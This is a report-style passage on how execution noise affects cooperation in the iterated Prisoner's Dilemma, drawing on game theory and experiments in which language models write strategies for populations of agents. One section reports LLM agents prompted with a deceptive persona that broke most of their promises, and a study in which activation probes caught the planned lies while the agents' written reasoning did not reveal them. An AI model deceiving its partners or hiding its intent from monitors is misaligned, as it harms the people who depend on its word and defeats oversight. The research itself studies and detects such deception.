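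Contrite Tit-for-Tat's weakness is perception noise. If one Contrite player misreads the other's cooperation as a defection, it retaliates. The other sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Each believes its own retaliation is justified, and their records of who is at fault never agree again. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the pair fall into the same alternating retaliation as two Tit-for-Tat players, averaging 2.5 points a round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from a misreading within two rounds, and random forgiveness works regardless of what caused the retaliation.

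Researchers disagreed about whether Win-Stay Lose-Shift is robust. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated populations of random strategies with mutation and selection, and found it more robust than Tit-for-Tat. Besides correcting mistakes, it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making the population easy for defectors to exploit. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory, and concluded that Win-Stay Lose-Shift was not robust. They found generosity highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrition even better against players who had.

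Part of the answer lies in the payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues show that a population using Win-Stay Lose-Shift can resist every invader, provided errors are rare, only if

$$5 + w < 3 + 3w,$$

where $w$ is the chance of another round. This would need $w$ to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A constant defector who meets Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns 5 and 1 in alternation, an average of 3, which is as much as the population's own members earn from each other. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, the population would be stable whenever $w$ exceeded 1/2. The payoffs in most language-model experiments happen to sit on the boundary.

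Boerlijst and colleagues note that Generous Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift do very poorly among defectors and can spread only after another strategy has made the population more cooperative. Contrite Tit-for-Tat invades defectors just as well as Tit-for-Tat does. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 simulated populations from pure defection, with a 0.1% error rate and new strategies appearing at random. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 5.5, 79 populations settled on Contrite Tit-for-Tat or close relatives of it. When the payoff was 3.5, 71 did. These simulations included only execution errors, which favoured contrition.

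Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a more cautious relative of Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which goes through two rounds of mutual defection after a mistake instead of one. It corrects both slips and misreadings, and under the standard payoffs it is stable if the chance of another round is above about 62%. But the pair loses 9 points with each slip, and a player that always defects exploits the strategy every third round.

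### When a defection is probably a slip

None of these rules takes into account why the partner defected. Generous Tit-for-Tat forgives one defection in three whether the partner has cooperated for 500 rounds or has never cooperated. A player who knew the error rate could do better by estimating how likely it is that the partner meant to cooperate.

Let $p$ be the probability, before seeing the move, that the partner intends to cooperate. A defection appears either because a cooperative move misfired, with probability $\varepsilon p$, or because the partner meant to defect and the move came out as intended, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule,

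$$P(\text{meant to cooperate} \mid \text{defected}) = \frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

A defection is more likely to be a mistake than deliberate when $\varepsilon p > (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p > 1-\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate and $p$ is the probability the player gave, before seeing the defection, to the partner intending to cooperate. With 10% noise, a mistake is the more likely explanation only if the player was already more than 90% sure of the partner's good intentions.

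Suppose a partner means to cooperate in a share $p$ of rounds, and noise flips 10% of its moves. If $p$ is 95%, then in 1,000 rounds the partner means to cooperate 950 times, and 95 of those moves come out as defections. It means to defect 50 times, and 45 of those moves come out as intended. Of the 140 visible defections, 95 are slips, or about 68%. If $p$ is 80%, only about 31% are slips.

The less noise there is, the more likely it is that a defection was intended. With 1% noise the threshold rises to 99%, and if a partner who intends to cooperate 95% of the time defects, the chance that it was a slip is only 16%. A second defection in a row is also strong evidence of intent. If a partner has a 95% chance of meaning to cooperate in both rounds and otherwise means to defect in both, the chance that two defections were both slips is only 19% under 10% noise. In a real match, though, the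 second defection might be a response to the other player's move in between.

### Two forgiving reasoners

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that reason in this way. The agents are small mathematical models, not language models, and they treat the partner's intention as hidden and the visible move as noisy evidence about it. They learn how the partner responds to each situation, and they choose moves partly to score points and partly to learn about the partner. Mahadew and Shock compared them with similar agents that assume every visible move was intended. Matches lasted 5,000 rounds under the usual payoffs, with 30 repetitions per condition.

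Without noise, two of the intention-inferring agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other. The next table compares their results under noise with the maximum possible, which is the share of rounds in which both moves would come out as cooperation if both players always intended to cooperate.

| Noise | Rounds in which both cooperated | Maximum possible | Learned probability of cooperative intent | Threshold from Bayes' rule |
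|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 95.4% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% | 81% | 90.7% | 90% |
| 15% | 25% | 72% | 76.1% | 85% |

The learned probability is the agent's estimate, a tenth of the way through the match, of how likely its partner is to intend to cooperate after a round in which both intended to. It is barely above the threshold at 5% and 10% noise but well below it at 15%, where the pair cooperate no more often than two Tit-for-Tat players would. The agents that take moves at face value have no such sharp drop. They cooperate less than the inferring agents at 5% noise, about as often at 10%, and more at 15%.

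Cooperation between two forgiving agents can collapse after one mistaken inference. A run of slips, or one slip at a bad moment, pushes the first agent's belief in its partner's good intent below one half, and it defects on purpose. The second agent correctly reads this defection as hostile and retaliates. The first agent then correctly reads the retaliation as deliberate, so its suspicion, which was wrong at first, has become true. Both agents have also recorded several hostile moves in their estimates of how the partner behaves, so each is less willing to excuse the next slip.

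Cooperation did not collapse when the inferring agents played Tit-for-Tat, and at 10% noise both sides cooperated in about 70% of rounds. Tit-for-Tat has no beliefs for mistakes to distort. It answers one cooperative move from the agent with cooperation, however long the two have been defecting, unless another mistake occurs. The agent's estimate of Tit-for-Tat's behaviour therefore stays favourable, whereas in a match between two inferring agents, each one's estimate depends on what the other has come to believe.

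Agents cooperated much more when they learned slowly. In shorter trials at 10% noise, agents with the planning horizon used in the main experiment cooperated with each other in 74% of rounds if they revised their estimates every 50 rounds, and in 17% if they revised them every 5. An agent that revises often can change its behaviour after a short run of bad luck, before the average has settled. The trials had only five repetitions each, but agents with other planning horizons showed much the same pattern.

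Starting beliefs mattered most near the noise level at which cooperation collapsed. Mahadew and Shock had some agents start out expecting their partner to reciprocate. At 15% noise, pairs of these agents both cooperated in 71% of rounds, almost the maximum possible, compared with 26% for agents that started with no expectation and 14% for agents that expected defection. At 5% noise, all three groups were between 79% and 89%. Cooperation is therefore still possible at 15% noise if neither agent concludes too early that the other is hostile.

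Mahadew and Shock told the inferring agents the true noise rate, which makes telling accidental defections from deliberate ones easier than usual. An agent that believed the rate was 5% when it was really 10% would need 95% confidence before excusing a defection. These agents had learned a confidence of only 90.7%. At that level, an agent with the wrong noise rate would put the chance that a single slip was deliberate at about two in three, and so would not excuse it.

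## What noise does to populations of language-model agents

Language models that look equally cooperative in games without noise can react very differently to an accidental move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models how the previous round had gone and asked for the next move, fifty times for each possible outcome. After mutual cooperation, all five cooperated. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, four models always defected, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated about a quarter of the time. The models differed most after defecting against a partner who cooperated and after mutual defection, the situations an accidental move tends to produce.

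These answers give a rule for each model, which we can use to calculate what two copies of the model would earn if 10% of their moves misfired.

| Model | Cooperates after exploiting the partner | Cooperates after mutual defection | Points per round against a copy, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 56% | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | about 100% | 2.62 |
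| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 42% | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 1.37 |

Without noise, two copies of GPT-4o would always cooperate and earn 3.00. With noise, two players who always meant to cooperate would earn 2.89. GPT-4o, however, defects after anything except mutual cooperation, so if noise changes one move, two copies keep defecting until it changes both moves at once, which has a one in a hundred chance each round.

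Pal and colleagues did not test noise, so these scores are only as accurate as the rules they are based on, and those rules change with the prompt. When the prompt also stated the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched to GPT-4o's rule, which would cut its score from 2.73 to 1.37. When the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

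### Noise sensitivity in balanced populations

In both 2026 population studies, each model wrote a second strategy library for the games with 10% noise. The results therefore combine the effect of the noise with the effect of any changes the model made to its strategies to handle it.

Noise sensitivity is the Cooperative equilibrium share without noise minus the share with noise, in percentage points. The values are for populations that start with four players of each attitude.

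| Model | Default | Refine | Prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | −1 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 14 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7 | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 8 | 18 | 14 |
| ChatGPT-4o (2024) | 11 | 10 | −3 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 12 | 17 | 9 | 13 |

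(The averages are the published ones, which sometimes differ by a point from the average of the rounded figures.)

The difference between two shares from 500 runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so the −1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro under Refine could both be due to chance. The two older models had only 100 runs per condition, so their standard errors are more than twice as large. The 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from separate studies, so the drop may not reflect progress.

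Noise sensitivity also depends on how high the Cooperative share was without noise. Under Refine, noise lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's share from 70% to 42%, the largest fall in the table, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's goes from 39% to 40%. GPT-5.4 Mini therefore has the worst score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best among the newer models, but GPT-5.4 Mini still ends with slightly more Cooperative wins.

The measure also ignores the Neutral share, although Neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as Cooperative ones. With noise, ChatGPT-4o's Cooperative share under Prose rises from 38% to 41%, which registers as a gain on this measure, but its Neutral share falls from 49% to 36% and its Aggressive share rises from 13% to 23%. Qwen3-Max under Default has a noise sensitivity of 18, while its Aggressive share rises from 1% to 44%.

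The Aggressive share is a better measure of how much cooperation a population loses than the Cooperative share. It rises under noise in all 24 combinations of the eight newer models and three prompt styles. In the twelve combinations with Chinese models, it rises by an average of 22 percentage points, nearly twice the average fall in the Cooperative share.

### Hidden aggression or weaker selection

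Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect. In a game without errors, a player who breaks a run of mutual cooperation must have meant to. Once errors are possible, the defection could be a mistake, so the other player has less reason to retaliate, and an aggressor who defects only occasionally may go unpunished.

A simpler explanation is that noise may raise the Aggressive share by making payoffs more equal. Cooperative players do well in games without noise because they earn a steady 3 points from each other, and noise disrupts this. If everyone's payoffs move closer together, the choice of which player to copy becomes closer to random, and the Aggressive share drifts up towards the 33% expected by chance. This can happen even if aggressors don't exploit other players any more successfully.

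The payoffs that Willis and colleagues published show that noise narrows the Cooperative players' lead over Aggressive ones for ChatGPT-4o under Refine, with four players of each attitude. Without noise, a Cooperative player's points per round, summed over its eleven matches, come to 31.05 and an Aggressive player's to 27.40, a lead of 13%. With noise, the totals are 27.71 and 26.30, and the lead is 5%. Both players lose points, but the Cooperative player loses about three times as many.

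With these payoffs, and with Cooperative and Neutral treated as one type, the takeover formula predicts an Aggressive share of 19% without noise and 26% with it. The simulations gave 19% and 28%. The same calculation works for other libraries. Each cell below gives the value without noise, then with it.

| Library | Cooperative lead in total payoff | Aggressive share from the formula | Aggressive share in 100 runs |
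|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 19% → 14% | 21% → 20% | 14% → 16% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 13% → 5% | 19% → 26% | 19% → 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 21% → 6% | 12% → 26% | 13% → 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 65% → 24% | 5% → 14% | 4% → 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 23% → 1% | 16% → 30% | 16% → 37% |

All ten predictions are within two standard errors of the simulations. The most extreme case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Refine, where two Cooperative strategies earn 2.86 points a round from each other without noise and 2.05 with it, which is less than each would earn if both chose their moves by coin toss. The Cooperative strategies have hardly any lead left, and the 37% Aggressive share is within sampling error of the 33% expected by chance.

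This agreement doesn't rule out hidden aggression, because successful exploitation would also show up in the payoffs. But exploitation would widen the payoff gap between an Aggressive player and its Cooperative opponent when the two play each other. In five of the six libraries from the two 2024 models, noise changes that gap by less than 0.1 points a round.

The exception is ChatGPT-4o under Prose, where the gap grows from 0.21 to 0.44. With these payoffs, the gap is always five times the difference between the two players' defection rates. The Aggressive player's defection rate was therefore about 4 percentage points higher than its opponent's without noise, and about 9 percentage points higher with noise. Its payoff also rose from 2.29 to 2.53 points a round with noise, while its opponent's barely changed. This pattern is consistent with aggression going unpunished. Weaker selection better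 explains the results for the other libraries.

### Where aggression gains an advantage

Weaker selection can raise the Aggressive share to at most 33%. If the share ends up clearly higher, Aggressive players must have had an advantage at some point.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports twelve shares under noise for the four Chinese models. Seven are above 33% and five are below, but several are not clearly different from chance. With 500 runs and twelve comparisons, a clear difference requires a share below roughly 27% or above roughly 39%. The grouping below is this report's reading of the published table, not a classification by Zúñiga Bolívar.

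| Aggressive share with noise, compared with chance | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Clearly above | Qwen3-Max Default (44%), DeepSeek V4 Pro Default (42%), GLM-5.1 Prose (41%), DeepSeek V4 Pro Prose (40%) |
| Too close to tell | DeepSeek V4 Pro Refine (38%), GLM-5.1 Default (35%), GLM-5.1 Refine (35%), Qwen3-Max Prose (31%), Kimi K2.5 Prose (31%), Qwen3-Max Refine (29%), Kimi K2.5 Default (28%) |
| Clearly below | Kimi K2.5 Refine (25%) |

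So weaker selection could account for eight of the twelve rises. In the other four, noise made aggression an advantage, but most of the rise may still come from weaker selection. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Default share rose from 9% to 42%, and weaker selection could explain all but the last nine points.

The Cooperative share also provides a test for the Western models, because weaker selection can lower it to 33% but no further. Subtracting noise sensitivity from the clean share leaves the Cooperative share at 33% or more in ten of the twelve Western combinations and six of the twelve Chinese ones. The two Western exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both under Prose, at 28% and 29%. This evidence is weaker than that from the Aggressive share, because Cooperative players can also lose to Neutral ones and the two studies converted strategies to code differently.

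Forgiveness could explain how noise makes aggression an advantage. Consider a population in which four players always try to defect and the other eight all follow one of the classic rules. This is close to Qwen3-Max under Default, whose Aggressive strategies never cooperated in the clean games. The shares below come from the takeover formula.

| Rule the other eight follow | Noise | A defector earns from them | They earn from each other | Aggressive share |
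|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | none | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 10% | 1.60 | 2.25 | 17% |
| Contrite Tit-for-Tat | 10% | 1.64 | 2.81 | 9% |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | none | 2.33 | 3.00 | 32% |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 10% | 2.54 | 2.74 | 46% |

If the eight players keep using Tit-for-Tat, noise cuts what they earn from each other by a quarter, and the defectors' share rises to 17%, still well below chance. If they switch to Generous Tit-for-Tat, they end their own feuds but also forgive a third of the defectors' moves, and the defectors win almost half the runs. Contrite Tit-for-Tat avoids both problems because it forgives only players who have made amends.

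A model that deals with noise by writing more forgiving strategies could therefore make its population easier to take over. Qwen3-Max's jump from 1% to 44% is about what a switch from Tit-for-Tat to random forgiveness would produce. It is a guess that the noisy library contains such a switch, but Zúñiga Bolívar released the strategies, so anyone could check by counting how many of the Cooperative ones forgive at random.

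Theoretical work also suggests that the choice of rule matters. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), when players follow fixed rules that respond only to the opponent's last move, any error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. If the rules also take account of the player's own last move, the advantage survives as long as errors are rare.

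### When players can send messages

Players who can explain themselves may not need to forgive at random. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested this with their Gemma-3-12B agents under 10% noise. Pairs played 30 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that either player could occasionally take an unintended action, but didn't give the rate.

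Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, which its opponent could not see. The deceptive prompt told the agent to care more about its own payoff than its opponent's, and suggested that it consider misleading the opponent. Every pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, an agent chose its move and then wrote one sentence, which its opponent saw before choosing its next move.

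With messages, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27, do not overlap.

Two games between neutral agents show how this can happen. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent, and the two began taking turns retaliating, a pattern familiar from Tit-for-Tat. By round 20 each had concluded that the other would not cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

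A message like this is useful only if the sender usually keeps its promises. After promising to cooperate, neutral agents defected 1% of the time and benevolent agents never did, but deceptive agents defected 83% of the time. Under 10% noise, Bayes' rule gives about a 92% chance that a defection following a neutral agent's promise was a slip, compared with about 2% for a deceptive agent. The opponent does not know which persona it is facing, but over a few rounds it can see whether the promises are kept.

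Deceptive agents earned less than the other two personas against every type of opponent, even though they could hide their aggression by blaming any defection on an error. Against a neutral partner, for example, a deceptive agent earned 1.69 points a round, while another neutral agent earned 2.33.

When higher-earning personas could spread and agents sent no messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the resampled data sets. With messages, the deceptive persona died out.

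Unlike the opponent, the researchers could tell planned lies from slips caused by noise. A classifier that read the model's internal activations perfectly separated the promises that deceptive agents meant to break from those that only noise had broken. A classifier that read the agents' private written reasoning did no better than chance. However, only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the sample were slips.

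Every game in the experiment had noise, so it measures how messages help under noise but not how much damage the noise does. Gemma-3-12B also cooperated little. Even with messages, benevolent agents chose to cooperate in only 33% of rounds, up from 28% without them. A larger model that rarely falls into mutual defection would have less to gain from messages, and it might also lie more convincingly.

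## When aggressive agents start in the majority

When each attitude started with four players, 14% of the runs with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies ended all-Aggressive. When Willis and colleagues started the same strategies with eight Aggressive players, two Cooperative and two Neutral, 66% did. How well a strategy does depends on how common it and its rivals are, because that determines which opponents its players meet. Game theorists call this frequency dependence.

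Part of the rise is expected because the chance benchmark goes up from 33% to 67%. But aggression was also much less of a handicap in the 8:2:2 populations, which finished only one point below their benchmark, than in the balanced populations, which finished 19 points below theirs.

### Two models from 2024

The published payoffs show why. The table below gives each player's total points per round for the 8:2:2 mix, calculated as before with Default strategies and no noise.

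| Player | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37 | 7 × 1.56 + 2 × 1.42 + 2 × 1.44 = 16.64 |
| Cooperative | 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38 | 8 × 1.41 + 1 × 2.99 + 2 × 2.98 = 20.23 |
| Neutral | 8 × 1.55 + 2 × 2.99 + 1 × 2.99 = 21.37 | 8 × 1.47 + 2 × 2.98 + 1 × 2.98 = 20.70 |
| Runs that ended all-Aggressive | 66% | 36% |

With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, the three attitudes tie, so which player is copied first is effectively random. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, a Cooperative player earns 22% more than an Aggressive one, even though two thirds of the population is Aggressive. The two models' Cooperative strategies score about the same. The results differ because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Aggressive players earn less than ChatGPT-4o's against every type of opponent, including each other.

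The takeover formula, with Cooperative and Neutral treated as one type, gives Aggressive a 36% chance of taking over for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 61% chance for ChatGPT-4o. Chance alone would give 67%, because the population starts four players away from being all Aggressive and eight away from having no Aggressive players. The ChatGPT-4o figure is lower because the payoffs tie only at exactly eight Aggressive players. On either side of eight, payoffs push the population further away, which makes the shorter distance less of an advantage. With only 100 runs, the observed 66% is consistent with both 61% and 67%.

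### Evolutionary stability and the invasion threshold

A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread in it. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* restates the original definition by Maynard Smith and Price. Either residents earn more against residents than newcomers do, or both earn the same against residents and residents earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against each other.

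ChatGPT-4o's Default aggressors earn 1.81 from each other, while a Cooperative player earns only 1.55 from them, so a lone Cooperative player would do worse than the aggressors. But Cooperative players earn 3.00 from each other, so enough of them arriving together would do better. The invasion threshold is the minimum number needed for this to happen.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, write $a$ for what newcomers earn from each other, $b$ for what they earn from residents, $c$ for what residents earn from newcomers and $d$ for what residents earn from each other. In a very large population, the newcomers have to make up more than

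$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}$$

of the total. For ChatGPT-4o, with aggressors as the residents, this is 24%. In a population of $N$ players, the two types score equally when the number of newcomers is

$$i^* = \frac{N(d-b)+(a-d)}{a-b-c+d},$$

which comes to 4.0 out of 12, or 33%. The threshold is higher in the small population because nobody plays against themselves. When there are four non-aggressors, each of them has only three friendly partners, while each aggressor has four to exploit. The 8:2:2 mix happens to sit exactly on ChatGPT-4o's threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the threshold is 1.7, so two non-aggressors are enough.

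In a small population, newcomers can also pass the threshold by luck. Nowak and colleagues therefore call a resident strategy stable only if a single newcomer earns less than the residents and has a chance below $1/N$ of eventually taking over, where $N$ is the number of players. A newcomer would have a chance of exactly $1/N$ if payoffs made no difference, which is 8.3% for twelve players.

Both models' aggressors meet the first condition. A lone non-aggressor would take over eleven of ChatGPT-4o's aggressors with a probability of 8.0%, just below the 8.3% expected by chance, so they also meet the second. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressors the probability is 16%, about twice the chance level, so they fail the second condition. Willis and colleagues described both models' aggressors as evolutionarily stable, adding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were easier to invade, but only ChatGPT-4o's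 are stable under the definition for finite populations.

Even that result is marginal. Under very weak selection, where payoffs hardly affect which player gets copied, Nowak and colleagues' condition narrowly favours the non-aggressors taking over.

### Newer models without noise

Zúñiga Bolívar ran the 8:2:2 mix 500 times per condition for four Western models in May 2026 and four Chinese models in August. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended all-Aggressive, first without noise and then with 10% noise. The chance benchmark is 67% in every case.

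| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 60 | 59 → 62 | 32 → 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 → 61 | 56 → 73 | 65 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 → 63 | 62 → 66 | 60 → 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 → 52 | 28 → 60 | 46 → 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 → 75 | 44 → 74 | 48 → 72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 → 77 | 43 → 58 | 36 → 67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 → 59 | 38 → 55 | 57 → 63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45 → 72 | 55 → 66 | 70 → 80 |
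| ChatGPT-4o (2024) | 66 → 59 | 49 → 63 | 35 → 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 36 → 41 | 50 → 60 | 41 → 61 |

Without noise, the newer models range from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default to 70% for GLM-5.1 under Prose. The latter is the only one of the 24 newer combinations above the 67% benchmark, and the difference is within sampling error.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default aggressors never cooperate with each other, so they earn 1.00 point a round when they meet. They do cooperate with Cooperative players in about 30% of rounds, and a Cooperative player earns 1.89 points a round against them. Even one Cooperative player among eleven aggressors would outscore them, so Cooperative players in this library don't need to reach a threshold number to have the advantage.

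Under Prose, GLM-5.1's Aggressive players earn 1.54 from each other, while a Cooperative player earns only 1.17 from them. In the 8:2:2 mix, an Aggressive player totals 19.2 and a Cooperative one 18.3. If Neutral players earn the same as Cooperative ones (the paper doesn't publish their payoffs), the mix would need five non-aggressive players, rather than its current four, for them to out-earn the Aggressive ones.

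What each type earns against Aggressive players generally helps predict the results. In six of the 24 newer libraries, Aggressive players clearly earn more from each other than Cooperative players earn from them, so a few Cooperative newcomers would start at a disadvantage. Those six populations ended all-Aggressive in 59% of runs on average, compared with about 37% for the other eighteen.

However, a high Aggressive share doesn't require stability. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 62% under Refine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 59%, even though Cooperative players outscore Aggressive ones in both libraries whatever the population mix. The average Aggressive payoff in each library is more than 90% of the average Cooperative one, so selection is weak and the outcome stays fairly close to chance.

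### Noise, and what a 60% share means

Noise raises the Aggressive share in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception is ChatGPT-4o under Default, where the share falls from 66% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the newer models, the Aggressive share with noise ranges from 52% to 80%.

Nine of the 24 newer combinations exceed 67%, three of them Western and six Chinese. The May paper's text reports two Western cases, but its table includes a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro under Prose at 70%. With 500 runs and 24 comparisons, a share has to be above about 73% or below about 60% to differ clearly from chance. Five combinations are clearly above chance: GLM-5.1 under Prose, Qwen3-Max under Default, Gemini 2.5 Flash under Prose, and DeepSeek V4 Pro under Default and Refine. Four are clearly below it, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5 under Default.

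Aggressive agents can take over a population most of the time even when they score lower than the others, as happened with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies under noise. In the 8:2:2 mix, an Aggressive player totals 19.3 points, a Cooperative one 21.3 and a Neutral one 21.2. Aggressive players also trail at every other mix, so each step of the process is tilted against them. They still took over in 59% of runs because they started with eight of the twelve places and needed only modest luck to gain the other four. The takeover formula gives 52% for these payoffs.

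The averages over the 24 newer combinations separate the effect of payoffs from that of the starting mix.

| Starting mix | Chance benchmark | Average Aggressive share without noise | Average Aggressive share with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4 | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| 8:2:2 | 67% | 42% | 66% |

Without noise, selection lowers the Aggressive share by 20 to 25 percentage points from either starting mix. With noise, the share ends on average almost exactly where it started, though it rises in some libraries and falls in others. This means that noise mostly keeps the population from recovering from an aggressive majority, and only sometimes gives aggressive agents an advantage.

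### Should a system start with a non-aggressive majority?

Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper recommends that noisy systems start with a non-aggressive majority or use cooperation mechanisms that withstand noise. The simulations support the first recommendation: all thirty libraries ended all-Aggressive more often from 8:2:2 than from 4:4:4, with and without noise. But the chance benchmark accounts for much of this difference. If selection has little effect under noise, a population that starts with fewer aggressive agents will have fewer aggressive takeovers, whatever the models are like.

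The advice also depends on the starting mix having a lasting effect. It must have one in these simulations, because no new agents join. In a real system, people would keep adding agents, some of them aggressive.

Suppose newcomers of both kinds arrive rarely and equally often. The population would then be all one kind nearly all the time, and would switch whenever a newcomer took over. With ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs, a lone aggressor has a 3.4% chance of taking over eleven non-aggressors, and a lone non-aggressor has an 8.0% chance of taking over eleven aggressors. In the long run the population would be all-Aggressive 3.4/(3.4 + 8.0), or 30%, of the time. The share is 37% for GLM-5.1 under Prose and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Default. The starting mix would affect only how long the first all-Aggressive or all-non-aggressive period lasts.

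*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes such a cycle among simple rules. A single Tit-for-Tat player has a 1.3% probability of taking over a population of 100 defectors, slightly better than chance. Unconditional cooperators then displace Tit-for-Tat because they avoid repeated retaliation after mistakes, and defectors in turn displace the cooperators.

In every phase of one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros reintroduced a player that chose its moves at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini still cooperated in 84% and 87% of their moves, almost the same as without the random player. The number of Gemini agents grew from two to three, while the number of GPT-4o-mini agents stayed at two. This was only one tournament, and a random player is a much milder test than a competent aggressor.

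In the simulations, every player must also play every other. If ChatGPT-4o's four non-aggressors in the 8:2:2 mix could refuse to play the aggressors, they would average about 3 points a round, and the aggressors, left with each other, would average 1.81. Clustering in space has a similar effect, and Nowak and colleagues mention it as a known way for cooperators to get started among defectors. Choosing partners might therefore affect the outcome more than the starting majority does, at least in two-player games, where withdrawing from a bad partner harms only that partner.

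Messages could also make the starting mix matter less, since they eliminated the deceptive persona in the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled data sets and an all-deceptive one in 26%, so both were stable in at least 12% of them, and in those the starting mix would determine which persona won.

Results for twelve players may also understate how firmly an aggressive majority holds in a population of thousands. Nowak and colleagues found that Tit-for-Tat has its best chance of displacing defectors, compared with a strategy that spreads by luck alone, in populations of intermediate size. In a very small group, a player who helps a partner is helping a large share of its competitors, while in a very large group a few newcomers almost never become common enough by chance for Tit-for-Tat to start doing better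 than defection.

Finally, each simulated population used strategies from only one model. Both of Zúñiga Bolívar's papers leave mixed populations to future work, and aggressive strategies that fail against the same model's Cooperative strategies might succeed against another model's. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one mixed tournament, but they didn't tell any of the agents to be aggressive. It had four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, a rule that infers its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The three language models cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves. Gemini had cooperated in only 85% when most of its opponents were classic strategies, which is frequency dependence in a model that chooses its own moves.

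The balance in a mixed system could also shift when a company updates its model, so an operator might lose a cooperative majority without adding any agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50% to 1.5% over four generations, while that of Google's rose from 8% to 57%.

### Early conditions in the Donor Game

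Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found different evidence that starting conditions matter, in a setting where new strategies keep appearing. Their agents played the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so the recipient could not repay the donor, and generosity could benefit the donor only through its reputation. Each donor saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

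In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve agents wrote strategies and played twelve rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more generous on average, GPT-4o's became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's showed little lasting change.

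Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population cannot avoid mutual defection.

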